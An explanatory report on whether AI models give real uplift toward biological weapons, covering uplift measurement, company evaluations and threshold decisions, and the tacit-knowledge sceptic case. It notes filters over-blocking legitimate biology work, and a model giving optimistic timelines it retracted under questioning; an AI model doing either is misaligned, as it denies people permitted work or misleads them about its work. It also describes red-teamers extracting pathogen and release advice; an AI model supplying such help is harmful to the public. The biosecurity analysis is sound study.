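# Real-world evidence of AI-enabled biological threats, and the reliance on AI companies' own tests

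## What would count as evidence, and how companies test their models

A biological weapon uses a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium, or a toxin produced by a living organism to injure or kill. Since about 2023, biologists, governments and AI companies have tried to find out whether AI could help someone make or use one. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models are trained on a great deal of published biology and can explain it step by step or suggest why an experiment failed, which could help someone developing a vaccine or someone planning an attack.

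AI companies already act as if the danger were real. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, such as refusal training and automatic filters, meant to stop harmful use. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to organisations that apply for access. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and a different model answers instead, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier Fable by about 85% because so many were false alarms that hindered legitimate scientists, but it kept virology and toxicology off limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude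 Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Governments also test models. American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this test among public biological evaluations.

As of late 2026, there are no publicly documented cases of a completed biological attack in which AI gave material help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as the reason well-informed people still cannot agree on how worried to be. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* makes a narrower claim than it may appear to. It finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a weapons project, bought materials or released a pathogen, but this does not rule out a person having done so with a chatbot's help.

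### Four grades of evidence

News about AI and biological weapons mixes four kinds of event, which differ a great deal in what they can prove. From the strongest to the weakest:

1. A completed attack in which AI made a difference. Someone released an agent, and an investigation showed that without the model the attempt would have failed or done less damage.
2. A plot in which the plotter used AI. Police or a court established the intent and found the conversations with the model, but no attack took place, or nobody could say whether the model mattered.
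3. Suspicious use that a company detected. An account asked for things that a weapon-maker might want, and the company closed it.
4. A test result. Someone set out to learn what the model would do, and nobody involved meant any harm.

Suspicious use involves real users, unlike a test, but their purpose usually stays unknown. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying they had used Claude in ways that "could support" weapons development. The Wall Street Journal described another such case in July, in which experts read a set of ChatGPT conversations and judged some of the answers lethally accurate. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* adds that OpenAI suspended the accounts without reporting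 them to American law enforcement. Unless someone investigates, the public cannot tell whether the people asking were plotters, novelists or teenagers testing the chatbot's limits.

The most widely repeated transcripts are evidence of the lowest grade. In April 2026 the New York Times published accounts from biosecurity experts who stress-test chatbots for AI companies, which SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had described how to alter a known pathogen to resist treatment and had identified a weakness in a transit system as a place to release it. Relman knows what to ask, which a novice might not. But he said that the chatbot gave some of the steps without being asked, which is harder to attribute to his expertise.

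An invented example shows how small changes in wording can turn a test result into a reported plot. A company hires a virologist to test a new chatbot, and after two days she has a plan that alarms her. The company writes in its release notes that the model "produced a plausible attack plan in expert testing". A newspaper runs the headline "Chatbot planned bioweapon attack", and a week later a columnist refers to "the plot that a chatbot helped to plan". Something similar happened in September 2026. The day after Anthropic reported use that "could support" weapons development, Elgan (2026) told newsletter readers in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* that such weapons were already being made.

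### Involvement and uplift

Even if a court file included a plotter's chat logs, it would still be unclear whether the model made the attack more likely to succeed. A damning log might contain only information that was also on the first page of search results, in which case the model made no difference. But two sentences of advice on a failed experiment might rescue a stalled project. A model can also set a plotter back by giving him wrong answers that sound confident.

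Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with other available resources, such as the internet. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should be organised around uplift. They say most current tests check whether a model ever produces dangerous content, rather than whether it increases the harm its users can do.

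The arithmetic is short, but it trips people up. Let p₀ be the probability that a given person succeeds at a given task with ordinary resources, and p₁ the probability that the same person succeeds with the model as well. Uplift can then mean either of two things:

- the difference, p₁ − p₀
- the ratio, p₁ / p₀

If the chance of success is 1% without the model and 3% with it, it is correct to say either that the model adds two percentage points or that it triples that chance. A rise from 40% to 42% is also two points, but the chance is only 1.05 times as high. A rise from 0.001% to 0.003% is also threefold, but it amounts to one extra success in 50,000 attempts.

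Expected harm depends on the difference, since the number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by p₁ − p₀. If the success rate were 3% instead of 1%, a hundred attempts would produce two more successful attacks on average. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and can therefore be compared between tasks scored in different ways. When p₀ is zero, any success with AI makes the ratio infinite, and they propose treating that case as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. A small experiment can raise this flag by chance. If the true success rate without AI were 20%, all ten people in a control group would still fail about one time in nine.

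Whether a test finds meaningful uplift can depend on how uplift is measured. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and their partners, defines uplift as "material" only if, among other conditions, a score rises by at least a tenth of its scale, or ten points on a scale of 0 to 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. A rise from 1% to 3% would meet neither requirement. A rise from 1% to 6% would meet only the fivefold requirement, and a rise from 40% to 52% would meet only the ten-point requirement. A finding of "no material uplift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the testers applied.

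Nobody can observe p₀ or p₁ for a real attack, so experiments measure a substitute, such as experts' scores for a written plan. A plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

### Whose chances of success

Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model. The debate concerns both novices trying to recreate a known agent and experts or state teams trying to make something new. Novices are numerous and start with a p₀ close to zero, so a slight improvement is large as a ratio but tiny as a difference. Experts are far fewer and already have some chance of success, but what they might build could do much more damage, and neither p₀ nor p₁ measures the size of the harm.

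Anthropic built the distinction into its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a model with CB-1 capabilities as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could substitute for the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised the CB-2 threshold in August 2026. Judgements from before and after that date may therefore not use quite the same standard.

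Anthropic treats its recent models as past CB-1 and short of CB-2. It repeats that finding in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes its tests of the model. In June, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. Because Anthropic treats its recent models as past CB-1, its assessments no longer focus on beginners. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that they now concentrate on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which surveys company positions, reports that OpenAI's own threshold, "High", was in force for biology and chemistry as of GPT-5.5, and that Google DeepMind put Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro below its critical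 level.

The definition of "novice" also varies. In biology, Gupta and colleagues admitted people who had passed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related subject but had not completed a degree in the field. Such a person is a plausible attacker, but has more training than the reader with high-school biology whom the Journal's experts had in mind.

Language models also differ from biological design tools, which are specialised programs trained on biological data such as protein structures or genomes. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find, whereas some design tools can propose genomes that do not occur in nature. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of present chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to a New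 York Times analysis relayed by enikos.gr, which adds that this may change as models built for biological research develop. Design tools are hard for outsiders to use. A reporter for the publication Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, got lost in AlphaFold's database. These tools are peripheral to this report because the companies' tests and misuse reports deal mainly with language models. The distinction will become less clear if chatbots learn to operate design tools for users.

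### The kinds of test

The cheapest test is a question set, or benchmark. Some, such as WMDP-Bio, use multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to lab work. The model has to identify what went wrong in an experiment, and its answers are compared with those of human experts. A computer can usually mark the answers, so a developer can run the same set on each new model and compare the scores. No human user takes part, so the scores measure what the model itself knows or can do.

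In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model in conversation, changing their approach as they go. This can reveal problems that a fixed set of questions would miss. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises rarely compare the results with what the same people could have done using a search engine, so uplift goes unmeasured. Developers sometimes estimate it instead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 to teams working on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that the work would take someone without it 15 working days. Both figures are expert opinions about p₀. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

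A planning trial adds a comparison with people who don't have the AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one run for Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

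The study by Gupta and colleagues is much larger, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and revised with it a day later. The graders did not know who had used the model. In biology, they rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the assisted plans, but by the study's rule the model gave no material uplift over a search engine. Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimates of whether they would have worked are specialists' guesses.

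Wet-lab trials run the comparison in a laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial, with ten beginners and a harmless task. These trials can detect tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. But they are slow and expensive, and most assessments of new models don't include them. The contents list of one Anthropic system card illustrates the usual mix of tests: several virology and computational biology tasks, one uplift trial, expert red-teaming, and a further round of red-teaming with CAISI, a US government body.

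### Ability and safeguards

The tests described so far can all measure a model's ability. Safeguard tests measure whether the product that the public uses will refuse requests it shouldn't answer. BioTIER, for example, has 542 prompts written by specialists. A public chatbot should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144. The test includes those 144 because a model that refused every question about viruses would get a perfect score on the 398 but be useless to a biologist.

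The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers commonly test ability on a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of ability. Testers also try to get the best performance they can from the model, which is known as elicitation, since too little effort would make it look less capable than it is. What a model can do without safeguards may differ greatly from what the public can get from it. Fable and Mythos, for example, have the same underlying ability, but a member of the public who asks Fable a virology question will probably get an answer from a weaker model. A high ability score describes what the model could produce if the safeguards failed or somebody stole it.

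The transcripts in the New York Times are evidence about safeguards, because they show what chatbots on the open market let through. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. They were making a claim about uplift, in effect that p₁ is about equal to p₀. A transcript, however alarming, contains no information about p₀.

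## The case for acting on company tests before any attack has happened

AI companies add safeguards to their models because of test results, although nobody can tell from a test how likely a real attack is. They defend this as a precaution. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI called it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

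Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) is the fullest statement of the case. Anthropic's researchers consider AI-assisted biological attacks low-probability, high-impact events, so someone can think an attack very unlikely without disagreeing with them. They add in a footnote that people inside the company disagree about how large the risk is, and even whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

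### Why not wait for an attack

A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to infect. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic uses COVID-19 to show the possible scale, citing estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths and about $16 trillion in total harm to the United States alone. It argues that even a modest rise in the risk of an attack with a known pathogen should be a high priority, and that a weapon engineered to be worse than any natural pathogen could do even more damage.

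When losses are that large, even a very small reduction in probability can be worth paying for. If safeguards lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 100,000, the expected saving would be $16 trillion divided by 100,000, or $160 million a year, in one country. If they lowered it by one in a billion, the saving would be $16,000 a year, which would not pay for one engineer to maintain the filters. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so people who accept every other step of the argument can still disagree about this one.

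A company can learn from most kinds of misuse as they occur. Fraud and malware, for example, cause many separate losses that investigators can study. Anthropic thinks that even chemical weapons would probably give some warning, because an attacker would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe. A contagious pathogen might cause one after a single release. Past chemical and biological attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties, so there is little experience to learn from. Anthropic concludes that such events are "hard to get early warning signs of and respond to iteratively". It also finds it hard to see how AI could help biological defenders as much as attackers, though it considers this more plausible in computer security.

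*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, reaches a similar conclusion from a public health perspective. It points out that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. It calls on governments to improve detection, but also argues for safeguards that work before there is anything to detect.

The argument for relying on tests in particular is that a developer can check whether a model is able to help make a biological weapon before releasing it, and so before an attacker can use it. An attack would reveal that ability much later. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need months to make such a weapon and would have to ask the model dozens of questions along the way. By the time the project was discovered, the model might have been on sale for a year.

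Anthropic also expects people who want weapons to turn to AI. It notes that terrorist groups quickly adopted encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media, and that people looking for weapons instructions moved from printed manuals to the internet. Unlike a website, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and tell a user which of two contradictory sources to believe.

Such a user would still need materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Anthropic and the Belfer researchers both think these physical obstacles are weakening as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more standardised, though neither claims they are gone. If they are right, lack of knowledge makes up a growing share of what still holds an attacker back, and a language model can supply knowledge.

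A high test score does not prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI concedes that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and cannot definitively predict misuse. The case for acting on these tests is only that a flawed warning before release is more useful than a reliable one after an attack.

### Why the developers run the tests

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. OpenAI runs some of its evaluations during training so its staff can see dangerous abilities emerge. Anthropic used an earlier version of Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, for the model's red-teaming and uplift trials. Anyone who obtained that version could get the help that the safeguards are meant to block, so a developer has good reason to share it with very few people. Anthropic brought in outside specialists, including Deloitte and the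 biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, but ran most of its evaluations in-house.

Developers also hold the record of what people ask their models, and outsiders see only what the developers choose to publish. OpenAI monitors its products for suspicious biological activity, suspends accounts, and in egregious cases may notify the police. This record exists only after a model is released, and companies have found parts of it less useful than they had hoped. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in 2025, it planned to search past conversations for signs that users had got round its filters. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of that work because it was not "actionable enough".

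Publishing the tests in full would let others check them, but it could also help an attacker. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic held back details of the attacks it worries about most "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". Anthropic's February 2026 report has several redacted passages. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promises to share high-level findings where they create no "information hazards", meaning information that could itself help someone do harm. It also cites "our own evaluations" as its grounds for believing that advanced models can meaningfully assist work in biology. Readers get the companies' conclusions and often the scores, but rarely enough detail to repeat the tests.

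Governments know some things that AI companies don't, especially who might want a biological weapon and what they are planning. Anthropic says it has learned a great deal from CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, but these collaborations are voluntary. According to the Belfer Center researchers, the United States has no comprehensive federal system that requires pre-release reviews or outside audits, or that lets officials stop a deployment. A developer about to release a model therefore has no official decision to wait for.

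Anthropic has to satisfy its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI its own Preparedness Framework. Each policy sets capability thresholds and ties them to safeguards, so staff need a test result before every major launch. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Both companies have a conflict of interest, because a company that finds its own model dangerous has to pay for safeguards or delay the launch.

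### How a score becomes a decision

Nobody can ethically test a real attack, so developers test whether a model can do tasks an attacker would have to complete, such as diagnosing a failed experiment or planning a long project.

A low score on a test of a skill that every attacker needs can rule out danger, but a high score cannot establish it, because an attacker might still fail for some other reason. Anthropic describes one of its tests, in which the model designs genetic sequences, as a "necessary but insufficient" indicator. Without a low score, the developer cannot clear the model and treats it as possibly dangerous.

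Some tests have a cut-off for deciding whether a result is reassuring. In one Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates used a model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. The company would count the result as reassuring if the plans contained at least 1.8 critical failures on average. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average was 5.6. This result is reassuring only if the participants got the best out of the model, because using it poorly would also produce bad plans.

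#### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together, but came to different conclusions about the safeguards they needed. Every earlier Claude model had run under AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, a baseline that includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds filters that screen questions and answers in real time, along with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A model reached the threshold for ASL-3 if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education who wanted to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That threshold closely resembles what Anthropic now calls CB-1.

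Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 but put Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed it. Anthropic explained that it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard because the model's results were clearly better. Some outside red-teamers had also told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

The planning trial that Deloitte graded shows how small the difference can be between clearing a model and not clearing it. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8 times that score, or 70%. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, so even the top of their range was well below the threshold. People using Opus 4 averaged 63%, also below the threshold, but their range of 50% to 76% included it. This comparison ignores any error in the internet group's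 score, and Anthropic did not base its decision on the trial alone. Every participant who used Opus 4 also made at least one critical error.

Anthropic then used Opus 4 as the reference point for later models, requiring ASL-3 for any model that automated tests showed to have similar or greater general ability. It now saves the more expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protection. By June 2026 Anthropic was writing that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The tests can now hardly change the CB-1 decision for its strongest models unless those models perform startlingly badly.

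#### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Before OpenAI made its decision, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told reporters in June 2025 that he expected some successors of o3, then a leading OpenAI model, to reach the "High" level in biology. OpenAI defines a "High" model in biology as one that could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create biological or chemical threats. It had placed o3 below that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Heidecke was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know well than about wholly new ones.

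A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, but that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and would treat the launch as High. It used almost the same words for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

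The label therefore reflects a decision about safeguards, which OpenAI made without having found that the model could help a novice. Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, as saying that nobody could be sure the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Those safeguards included refusals and automatic systems that pass suspicious requests to experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, called the classification a "significant step" in its *Risky Business*.

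The emphasis on severity also explains why OpenAI sets such a high standard for its filters. Heidecke told Axios that 99% accuracy would not be enough and that the company needed near perfection. OpenAI says that more than 900 million people use its products each week. If one in a million of them made a dangerous request each week, a filter that caught 99% of those requests would still miss about nine.

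#### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, June 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its models had CB-1 or CB-2 capabilities, and the CB-2 decision was close enough for the exact wording of the definition to matter. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind. Anthropic adds that a well-resourced team with such a model could take a weapon from design to use without recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

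Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, while admitting that it was not certain the model had passed that threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but described it as "near the border".

The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the line came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without such an expert beat all three pairs with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six pairs, and Anthropic describes no comparison group that worked without the model, so it is hard to tell how far ahead the plant-disease experts would have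 been without it.

However, reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they considered new. It went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them, and it gave optimistic timelines that it retracted under questioning. Anthropic also took into account that AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests. The company could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

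Anthropic reasoned differently about CB-2 than it had about Opus 4. In 2025 it asked whether it could rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3, and it applied ASL-3 because it could not. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence on both sides and made a best judgement. It believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", and that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic probably could not have ruled out CB-2 if it had applied the test it used for Opus 4.

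The wording of the threshold had also changed shortly before. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company terms, the older description centred on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer one required the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a finding that Mythos 5 would materially help expert teams is much more consistent with the model being below the new threshold than below the old one. Anthropic revised the threshold again in August.

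The doubt affected the release. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters on advanced biology and limited the biological abilities of Mythos 5 to vetted users. It also warned that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights. Overall, it judged the risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

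Anthropic has kept to this position in its later decisions. In September 2026 it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before. Later that month, its card for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the finding on both thresholds.

### Whether "cannot rule out" has a stopping point

Critics of rule-out reasoning object that it has no natural stopping point. No finite set of tests can prove a model harmless, and models keep improving, so each new one is harder to clear than the last. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Human experts average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. By February 2026 every Claude model in Anthropic's comparison had beaten that score, including those under the lighter protections, and Anthropic was reporting the score only to show the trend. If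 a developer adds restrictions whenever it is unsure, and it is always unsure, the restrictions will only grow, and much of the burden will fall on legitimate biologists.

When Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 in 2025, it presented the precaution as reversible. It said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed, and it still required ASL-3 for models of that strength. Fable's biology blocks were cut in August 2026 because of false alarms, not because new tests showed that the model was less dangerous. The promise to relax the rules for a model that proves safe has therefore barely been tested so far.

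A better reply is that the method does clear some models. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 but not Opus 4, and it also gave the lighter protections to Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out after both. OpenAI placed o3 below High. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, though it was somewhat uncertain about this too. But the models that developers clear are the weaker ones, and today's frontier models will be among the weaker ones next year.

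Supporters of acting before an attack can also argue that a precaution needs less proof when it disrupts less research. The ASL-3 filters of 2025 covered a narrow band of weapons-related work. Anthropic designed them to stop long sequences of detailed help and did not try to hide single facts that anyone could look up. Scientists with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, and one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt scientists. The argument is weaker now because Fable's filters catch ordinary research along with dangerous work. A restriction that sends most biologists to a weaker model needs a better justification than uncertainty about the risk.

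*Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of the company's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company can now decide that a doubt is too small to act on, which gives it a way to stop adding restrictions. The change also leaves more to the judgement of the people who want to release the model, and makes it harder for anyone else to tell when they have broken their rule.

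Laboratory evidence would give a developer the most convincing grounds for clearing a model that passes every written test. Both companies have backed wet-lab trials with beginners. A large trial would provide those grounds if beginners with a model did no better than those without one.

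## The case that the danger is overstated

AI companies restrict their models because a model might supply knowledge that an attacker lacks. Sceptics reply that a lack of information has rarely stopped people from making biological weapons. Few groups tried in the past century, and some that had detailed instructions and trained staff still struggled for years. Sceptics add that officials and experts have warned since the 1980s that some new technology was about to make such weapons easy to produce.

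### What past attackers had and what they achieved

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, collected every case he could find in open sources in which terrorists, criminals or covert government agents had allegedly taken an interest in biological agents. By the end of 2000 he had investigated 269 cases. He could substantiate only 27 that involved terrorists, and 13 of those were threats or hoaxes. Five groups had used an agent or tried to, and he could verify illnesses in only one case.

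The group responsible was the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon. In September 1984 its members contaminated salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, to keep residents from voting in an upcoming election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* traces most of the infections to ten of the town's 36 restaurants. The attack made 751 people ill and put about 45 in hospital, but nobody died. With proper treatment, salmonella kills fewer than 1% of patients, according to George Washington University. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene, and investigators took a year to find matching bacteria in a laboratory at the commune. Two of the cult's leaders served 29 months in prison. The plan succeeded largely because it was modest, requiring a laboratory but little skill and probably little money.

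Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, wanted to kill on a far larger scale. It had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and a policy of recruiting Japan's brightest graduates, as the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. Aum is best known for releasing sarin, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed 13 people. But its separate biological programme apparently hurt nobody. The cult tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, allegedly targeting an American naval base among other places. Carus found no evidence that it had produced any pathogen or toxin.

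Scholars disagree about how much biology Aum's members knew. Carus cites press reports that some had training in microbiology. In the January 2024 podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* (Hear This Idea), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, maintains that the people in the programme had no relevant expertise. An AI model that explained biology might have helped Aum if it had no real biologists, but if it had them and failed anyway, it lacked something other than explanations.

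In October 2001, letters containing anthrax reached American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great", but the FBI eventually determined that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the American government, was solely responsible. His specialist training and access to highly secure laboratories meant he didn't need an organization or a lot of money.

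Sceptics can point out that Ivins, one of the country's leading specialists, killed only five people. That death toll is a poor guide to what he could have done, because posting letters to chosen recipients is not an attempt to kill as many people as possible. The case also shows that one person with enough skill can carry out a lethal attack alone. A model that could replace much of that skill would be dangerous, which is the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, but it still could not have given an outsider access to Ivins's laboratory.

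### Why written instructions were not enough

The main explanation for these failures comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who with a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) concluded that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail, because much of what it also needs is tacit knowledge.

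She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, where her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed the weapon and sent it to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The staff there had samples and extensive written protocols, but they could not make the weapon until a team from the Russian institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site's equipment, staff and conditions then took another three years. In all, it took five years to produce the weapon at Stepnogorsk, and the finished version differed from the original.

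Eminent scientists also had to learn the work almost from the beginning. When the Soviet Union set up the Vector laboratory in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university. They spent about five years learning weapons work, even though specialists from another Soviet facility trained them. The American programme had no such teachers, though it could draw on scientists from Harvard and MIT. Its veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough to use them as weapons.

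Some of what these people learned is hard to put into words. Biologists sometimes say that their cells look "happy", and a newcomer learns what that means by looking at many cells with someone who already knows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes a young Belgian scientist who went to a laboratory in New York to learn a routinely taught step in growing a virus. After a year he could do it, but he couldn't repeat it back in Belgium, possibly because the water was slightly different.

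Other skills belong to a team rather than to any one member, so they tend to disappear when the team breaks up. Secret programmes have particular trouble building such teams because their managers, to avoid detection, keep staff from talking to one another. A scientist with a problem may never learn that a colleague has solved it. Managers also favour loyalty over expertise. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa at one point put a dentist in charge of one of its biological weapons facilities. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited.

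On this view, a chatbot provides more of what failed programmes already had. It can produce a protocol, but a beginner cannot tell which steps are wrong, and even a correct protocol has to be adapted to local conditions. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill depends partly on muscle memory and trained senses, which people develop with a mentor and not from text, however much they read.

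Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that most assessments of new technology stop at the design of an agent. The agent still has to survive production, storage and delivery, and each stage requires different skills. A chemical example from 2022 shows how far a design can be from a weapon. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had an AI system for designing safe drugs look for poisons instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands of highly toxic molecules. The result caused widespread alarm, but the researchers had made none of the molecules, and very few promising drug designs survive development.

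#### Replies to the tacit-knowledge argument

The Soviet case also counts against the sceptics. The Soviet Union did produce biological weapons, so people could get past the barrier with enough time, money and teaching. The staff at Stepnogorsk, who had failed when working from documents, succeeded when they had teachers. A chatbot that answers questions while an experiment is going wrong falls somewhere between a document and a teacher, and the argument depends on which it resembles more.

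Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI is much closer to a written document than to an experienced colleague. She argues that people pass on tacit skill by working side by side for months, often without noticing. When a podcast host asked her about a machine that could look at a dish of cells and tell the user whether they were healthy, she doubted that any technology could capture that kind of judgement. Experiments with beginners in real laboratories can test whether she is right.

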